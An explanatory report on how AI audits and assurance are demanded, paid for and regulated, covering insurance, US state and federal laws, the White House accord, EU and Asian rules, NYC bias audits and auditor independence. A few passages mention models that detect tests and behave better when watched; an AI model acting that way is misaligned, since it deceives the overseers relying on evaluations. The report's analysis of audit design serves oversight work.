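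Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option of using it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Policy renewals will make it clearer how many companies have lost cover.

The three standard exclusions matter less to the bank than they appear to, because general liability insurance covers harms such as injuries and property damage, while wrongful refunds are a financial loss. CSIS notes that covering such losses requires a separate crime policy, which most companies do not have. Professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's work, is a bigger concern for the refund agent's supplier. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to these policies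 too.

Exclusions can increase demand for audits. A company with full insurance at a fixed premium gains nothing from the $40,000 audit, because the insurer would have paid the $10 million. If the insurer excludes AI, the company bears the loss again and the audit becomes worth buying. This works only if the company knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose firm DLTASKOP plans to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). A company that notices the exclusion may also decide not to use AI, which worries CSIS.

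### Specialist policies and the value of a certificate

Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a system fails to meet an agreed target, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers customers' financial losses from a model's errors, with limits of up to $25 million. Testudo, which started selling AI insurance in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI.

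AIUC makes the closest link between testing and insurance. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, presents insurance as an alternative to both government rules and voluntary promises, according to Fortune (2025). Reinsurance News reports that AIUC says the price and availability of its insurance depend directly on audit results. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million. ElevenLabs was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers its voice agents and followed 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

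The tests average about 417 per category. By the 3/n rule, a category with no failures could still have a true failure rate of 0.7%. The tests can reveal common faults, but an insurer needs other evidence to price rare, expensive ones.

In the audit example, a certificate would be worth $100,000 a year to an insurer that covered the whole loss. If the insurer cut the premium by $60,000, it would keep the other $40,000, and the customer would be $20,000 better off after paying for the audit. ElevenLabs' announcement shows that a certificate can help a company get insurance, but it gives no premium, limit or discount, so it doesn't show that a certificate makes insurance cheaper.

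Zeltser also points out that AIUC sells insurance on agents it tests and certifies itself. Its founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. This argument is stronger the more of each loss AIUC pays. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist says "leading insurers" are offering the cover, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk.

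AIUC's competitors rely on other evidence. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI, which is cheaper but depends on honest answers. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A supplier that builds on another company's model is harder to insure, because neither the supplier nor the insurer can inspect the model.

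### Too few claims to set a price

Insurers normally set premiums from years of claims, but AI has produced too few claims, and their size varies enormously. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that use AI but don't develop it barely appear. Either these companies have had few losses, or they have covered them without making them public.

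An insurer needs claims data to confirm that audits reduce losses. Suppose it follows 100 audited companies and 100 unaudited ones for a year. If audits cut the chance of a large loss from 2% to 1%, it should expect one loss in the first group and two in the second, a difference that luck could easily reverse. It would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few insurers will have that many AI customers soon, so for now an audit discount has to be based on engineering judgement.

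A shared record of incidents would help. CSIS proposes that NIST run a database modelled on the one where American pilots report near-misses. The database would be cheap, and near-misses are more common than disasters, so insurers could learn from them sooner.

A fault in one frontier model could also lead thousands of insured companies to make claims in the same week. Audits of each company's procedures would not prevent this, so insurers have a reason to want the frontier developer audited as well. At present, they have little influence over developers. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would leave no outside insurer to demand an audit.

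*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two AIUC colleagues, 2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each developer would then pay for the others' carelessness, so it would have a reason to check on them. All of them would also want to keep the standards affordable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring.

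### Will insurers insist on audits?

Brundage expects insurers to play a particularly important role and told Fortune that "insurance moves fast". AIUC, which would benefit if he is right, is one of the donors to his institute, AVERI. There are good precedents for insurers playing this role. American fire insurers founded the association that writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

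Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on making their customers more secure. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. A customer facing a demanding audit could often find an insurer with a shorter questionnaire. The market also took about 20 years to mature.

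AI insurers face the same competition with even less data. Customers also may not be eager to buy. The head of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty thinks it may take real losses before businesses buy (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). However, in a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Insurers will probably ask for audits first where one customer's loss could be very large and rely on questionnaires for everyone else.

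### Skills, access and unclear standards

Some customers would pay for an audit but do not know what to ask for. Karner and colleagues found that people used "assurance" to mean anything from a narrow technical test to a complete compliance system. Senior officials and procurement staff often did not know what evidence they could request from suppliers. Some assumed that any system the government had bought must already have been checked. Others saw assurance as a delay, and one interviewee said colleagues valued it less than "running toward delivery".

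The assurance firms that spoke to the DRCF also complained that standards were unclear. Many wanted technical standards that everyone accepts, though some thought standards for particular uses would help more than broad frameworks. They warned that assurance could become box-ticking if enforceable rules didn't back the standards, and that laws would be hard to enforce without standards. They said regulators should do more to promote assurance. These firms have a commercial interest in making these points, but public officials told Karner and colleagues about many of the same problems.

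Access is a problem when the customer did not build the system it wants checked. A bank may be willing to let an auditor in, but its supplier or the developer of the underlying model may refuse. Some assurance firms have clients write access rights into their purchasing contracts. Others place staff in the client's team or examine systems remotely. In defence and security, the auditor may also need clearance before it can learn what the system is for, and some officials distrust any checks outside government control.

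Firms also struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, security, law and the customer's field. Even large firms may lack specialists in subjects such as facial recognition. Karner and colleagues found that some assurance firms in defence concentrate on frontier AI, although the armed forces need checks on many other kinds of system.

### Promising to buy audits that do not exist yet

A firm will not train specialists or build new tests if its contract may end after a short pilot. Karner and colleagues suggest subsidies and partnerships lasting several years. An advance purchase commitment goes further, because buyers promise to pay for a product before it exists, provided it meets conditions they have set.

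Suppose a start-up needs $3 million to develop a new audit for refund agents and would then earn $50,000 on each audit it sold, before counting the development cost. It would need 60 sales to break even, but every bank would rather wait until the method has worked elsewhere. If 20 banks each promised to buy four audits, the start-up could expect $4 million and show investors the signed contracts. The banks would owe nothing if the method failed the agreed test.

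In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward future purchases of vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so the buyers could specify what they wanted. AI audits are harder to specify. A commitment to buy "a good safety audit" would encourage auditors to offer cheap ones, while a very detailed commitment could tie buyers to a method that becomes useless with the next generation of models.

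Grants are better for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as testing a model that detects when it is being tested, because researchers get paid even if their first idea fails. The British government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund can support this kind of work. Purchase commitments suit checks that buyers already understand and will need repeatedly. British police forces, for example, could jointly order five years of accuracy and bias tests for facial recognition, which would give a testing firm a reason to hire the specialists it lacks.

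## Which laws and public pledges now require audits?

Governments can also create demand for audits by requiring them. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the only law signed in the United States that requires frontier developers to buy an audit, starting in 2028. Other measures set rules for auditors, are still bills, or rely on pledges. New York City's law on hiring tools is much narrower, but it has been in force long enough to show what happens after a mandate begins.

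| Measure | Who must be audited | Who does it, and how often | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party, yearly | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Signed; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations designated by the state, if a company chooses to hire one | The state's criteria for auditors | None for going without an audit | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
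| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only | A register of auditors | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Signed; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | No audits; a commission studies licensing | The commission's report | None | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years | An independent auditor, yearly; also a licensed body, continuously, for the largest | A redacted audit report | $1 million per violation per day | A bill, not law |
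| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | An external auditor or evaluator | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of the systems | The maker itself or an outside body, before sale and after major changes | A database entry for many systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law; duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
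| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor, yearly | A summary of the results | $500, then $1,500 per violation | Enforced since July 2023 |

### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From that date, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. Starting a year later, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The earlier frontier laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) require no audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

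The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The refund agent's supplier would be exempt because it builds on somebody else's model. A company that had spent billions on training but sold little would also be exempt.

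The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have previously employed or contracted people who understand the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't need a licence or accreditation. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

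The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The most important duty is to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But each developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous, so a developer with lax thresholds could follow them and receive a clean report. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a similar limit, since a careless supplier can hold a certificate.

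Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state also receives the redacted copy, and if it asks for the report, the developer can make the same redactions. This is a serious weakness, because an Illinois audit could have gaps like those in METR's report on Anthropic's research. A better rule would give the attorney general the full text in confidence.

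Only the attorney general can sue. The fine for going without an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The maximum first fine would be well above the likely price of a limited audit (AAL-1) but no higher than that of a moderate one (AAL-2), so it gives developers a good reason to buy an audit but little reason to pay for a thorough one.

The public may have to wait until 2029 for the first reports. The act requires developers to retain an auditor every year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins, so some work could come earlier. Cooley warns clients that an audit report can guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. If developers take this advice too far, they may keep their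 frankest assessments in privileged documents that an auditor might not see.

### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants will have to show their qualifications and submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency will also write procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its work, has poor cybersecurity or lets a conflict of interest impair its independence.

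The text states that no company has to hire an IVO to develop or use AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Companies do have one modest legal incentive to be audited. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The bank might prefer an IVO for this reason, but nobody knows yet how much weight a court would give the IVO's report.

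AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines this term as an audit of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. Under that definition, a firm that checks whether the refund agent complies with a California law would need to register, but one that only measures how often the agent pays fraudsters probably would not.

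Registered auditors must put their registration number in their advertising and give each client a signed report. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but according to the final digest, the bill now only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

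Under the two Californian laws, a firm can sell audits without becoming an IVO. From 2029 it may need to register, but registration mainly involves supplying information and paying a fee, and the stricter test of expertise remains optional. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore goes too far when it describes the laws as creating a licensing process for IVOs.

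Virginia is at an earlier stage, with no IVOs or audit duty yet. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for IVOs and, if so, whether to license them. The commission is to consider the risks, the metrics for measuring them, other states' methods and the cost, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The governor approved the law on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The report was due on 1 November, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

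### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

A bipartisan group of House members introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes that draft's section on third-party audits. The new bill would divide developers into tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

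The bill would require a yearly independent compliance audit of every "large" developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Because its revenue threshold is so low, it would cover companies that Illinois does not. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would assess the developer continuously and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

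An IVO would have a much harder task than an Illinois auditor. It would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model might, for example, speed up cancer research but also slightly raise the chance of an engineered pandemic. There is no agreed method for comparing the two, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree. Still, the bill would require IVOs to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Illinois, a developer can avoid that judgment by choosing convenient thresholds.

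The federal bill also has stricter penalties. A developer that delayed a required audit by 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 315 among the laws the bill would override. If the bill became law before 2028, Illinois might never receive an audit report.

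OpenAI seems willing to accept this exchange. In June 2026, it proposed writing the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single national rule would save companies from preparing for several different audits. It would also leave no state rules to fall back on if Congress later weakened the federal ones.

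The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees in July. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three House members published an outline for another law on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, though sponsors can reintroduce it. A federal audit mandate before 2027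 now looks very unlikely.

### The White House accord

While these bills waited, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

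1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement to manage financial risk. The fourth layer addresses the gap that Casper and his colleagues found between serious findings and documented responses. A board committee with a duty to follow up could close that gap inside a company, but outsiders would still depend on the company to tell them how it responded.

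The auditor's role is much vaguer. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The accord doesn't define "independent" or "auditors", so a company could claim to have kept its promise whether it hired METR for a year or a consultancy for two weeks. OpenAI already counts its agreement with Goodfire towards its commitments, though that agreement mostly helps OpenAI's own researchers.

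The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. It says governments may eventually need to turn the measures into law. Meanwhile, Illinois may unintentionally give the promises some legal force. SB 315 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This ban has no delayed start date, so from January 2027 a large developer that falsely claimed an outside auditor had approved its safeguards could face a fine. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a vague claim would be hard to challenge.

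### Government testing before release

The federal government also tests some models itself. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-security agency to decide which models count as frontier models and to design a voluntary review. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developers could help select.

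The leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration decided not to publish it. People familiar with the discussions told Nolan (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

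Unlike an audit, this review gives the public neither criteria nor a conclusion, so the bank can't learn from it whether a model passed or what passing means. Government specialists may still find dangerous capabilities that a private tester would miss, because they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

Another limitation is that the government reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, which would be too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Critics have also attacked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, says a rulebook that only companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with unofficial government approval.

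### When the EU requires an outside body

The EU's AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for "high-risk" systems, but in most cases the maker can do it alone. Article 43 of the act sets out who must assess what:

- **Most sensitive uses**, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control: the maker checks its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies.
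- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition: the maker can assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved for this work.
- **AI in products that already have EU safety rules**, such as medical devices and lifts: the assessment follows the rules for the product, which often require a notified body.

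The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the bank bought a system that decides who gets a loan, the supplier would have to carry out a conformity assessment, but could do so without involving anyone outside the company. The CE mark would show that the supplier accepts legal responsibility for its claims, but not that anyone else has checked them. The supplier would have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. National authorities can inspect the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

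Self-assessment is cheap and avoids a queue for the few organisations able to do the work, though it is weakest where a company has the most to hide. The condition for biometric systems is a sensible compromise, because a maker that follows a detailed standard has less room for its own judgement. But the compromise depends on the standards being ready, and European standards bodies fell well behind schedule.

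That delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A testing firm that had hired staff for the original date now has to wait 16 months for much of this work. Accountants had the same problem when the EU delayed its sustainability rules.

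Frontier models fall under a separate part of the act. Their developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risks, but the act doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, does call for independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. If more qualified evaluators were available, fewer developers could use that exception.

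### Assessment duties in Asia

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company can assess the service itself or hire an outside firm, and officials review the filing. Much of the assessment concerns whether the model produces politically forbidden content, so passing it is weak evidence that an agent would resist fraud.

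South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, mostly encourages checks rather than requiring them. Companies must determine whether their system counts as "high-impact", a category that includes uses in health care and lending. They should then "endeavour" to assess its effects on people's rights and to obtain certification, and public agencies should give preference to products that have been through these checks. Vietnam's AI law, as written, goes further. Cooley reports that it requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before use and after significant changes.

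### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to make companies buy audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is

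0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may keep using this tool as long as it publishes the ratio, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how employers responded by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

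The other 373 employers may have acted lawfully. Some may not have used automated tools. Others could have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a tool's ranking alongside each CV can conclude that it needs no audit, and doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was lawfully exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

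The same discretion may have distorted the published results. Nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that most tools treated candidates fairly. But an employer that received a bad result also had a strong reason to reconsider whether the law covered its tool.

The 16 experts and practitioners whom Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) described further obstacles. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Auditors struggled to get data because an employer often holds the hiring records while a software vendor controls the tool. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors found some customers, but most employers thought the audit requirement did not apply to them, so audit firms could hardly plan their growth around it.

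The state comptroller later examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved. Those who tried to complain might also have failed, since the city's 311 hotline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls on the subject. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

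Weak enforcement probably mattered more than low fines. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year could in theory cost an employer

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that considered only money would buy one when the chance of paying the full fine was above about 4%. Few employers would have put the chance that high, since there were two complaints in two years across the whole city.

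Other mandates have produced audits more reliably. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley mentions as a precedent for SB 315, requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission decides which services the law covers and publishes their names, so companies cannot quietly decide that they are exempt. It can also fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, though whether the audits were good enough is a separate question.

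Illinois's law is closer to this model than to New York City's. Its thresholds are numerical, the companies above them are few and well known, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. A developer could still understate how much computing it used for training, which outsiders can't easily check. But if a company on the list has published no audit report by early 2029, a journalist could quickly notice, and the attorney general could act without waiting for a complaint.

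## Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

Illinois will let each frontier developer choose and pay its own auditor. Companies already buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and most financial audits the same way. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client to one that finds fewer.

Suppose a certifier makes $20,000 a year from the refund agent's supplier and expects the contract to last five more years, so the contract is worth $100,000. A critical report would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, so being strict costs the certifier $40,000 on average. If c is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and P is what the certifier would then lose in fines and reputation, being strict pays only when

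c × P > $40,000

If the chance of exposure is 2%, P must be more than $2 million. Few small certifiers have that much to lose.

A company can also get a biased result from honest auditors by hiring several and publishing only the most favorable audit. Suppose the refund agent should fail its audit, but each auditor has a one-in-ten chance of missing the fault. If the company hires five auditors, it has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵).

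Developers often pressure auditors in subtler ways than threatening to switch to another one. Desai gives the example of a developer that disputes a finding or pushes to narrow the scope of the assessment. Auditors are under more pressure when they also sell other services to the same client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also raises concerns about assessors who own shares in an AI company or hope to work there.

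### A trial with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke. As safeguards, Gujarat already required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

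The system still worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year trial with the state's regulator. They studied 473 factories in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

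- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

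Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

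Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who wasn't retested could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe from the factory, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. The trial also suggests that milder reforms may not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors were already filing false reports despite certification, rotation and the threat of a ban.

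### Bond ratings before and after S&P charged issuers

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

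Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. This suggests that S&P was pleasing the issuers, its new customers.

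However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. The proposed explanation is that companies share more confidential information with agencies they hire.

A more recent result is hard to explain by better information. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises when an agency downgrades the borrower. For example, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have added about $225,000 a year if Disney had borrowed the full amount. Loans like this make it possible to compare cheap and expensive downgrades of the same company.

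When a downgrade's cost to the client rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a downgrade fell by 26% relative to the average. The rating agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade clients likely to bring them more profit. They behaved the same way after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could do little to hide their financial troubles. Each result might have another explanation, but it is hard to find one that fits them all.

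The two sets of findings are compatible. Being paid by the client may give an assessor better information and also make it more lenient on issues where bad news would hurt the client most. At a frontier developer, those would usually be issues that could delay a release, so a second assessor should check them first.

Some buyers can allow for the bias. The banks that made the loans charged more interest where the agencies' conflict of interest was greater. Investors who bought the loans later mostly didn't, and banks sold the most affected loans sooner. Similarly, a large bank with its own AI engineers might give less weight to a lenient auditor's certificate, while a small shop buying the same refund agent might take the certificate at face value.

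### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's system would be easier to copy for products like the refund agent than for frontier models. Many companies sell such agents, so a scheme could assign auditors to them at random. A second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the audits and compare the rates of wrongful payment it finds with those the auditors reported. An auditor who faked five reports would have a 67% chance of at least one being retested (1 − 0.8⁵).

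The retests should be unannounced, as they were in Gujarat. A factory that knew when the auditor was coming could switch on its cleaning equipment for the day, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test. A laboratory could disguise its retests by mixing them with ordinary customer requests.

Frontier AI has far fewer auditors to choose from than the trial did, where 42 audit firms were working for the factories in the first year. A frontier scheme might have only a few evaluators for each kind of risk. Drawing at random from all of them could send specialists in AI deception to test safeguards against biological weapons, so the draw would have to be limited to evaluators with the right expertise, and sometimes there would be only one.

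Accuracy is also harder to define for frontier AI audits than for pollution audits. Pollutants have units and legal limits, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If evaluators earned more when a second team agreed with them, they would have a reason to guess what that team would say. Pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on results that another team can reproduce, such as how often a particular attack broke a safeguard.

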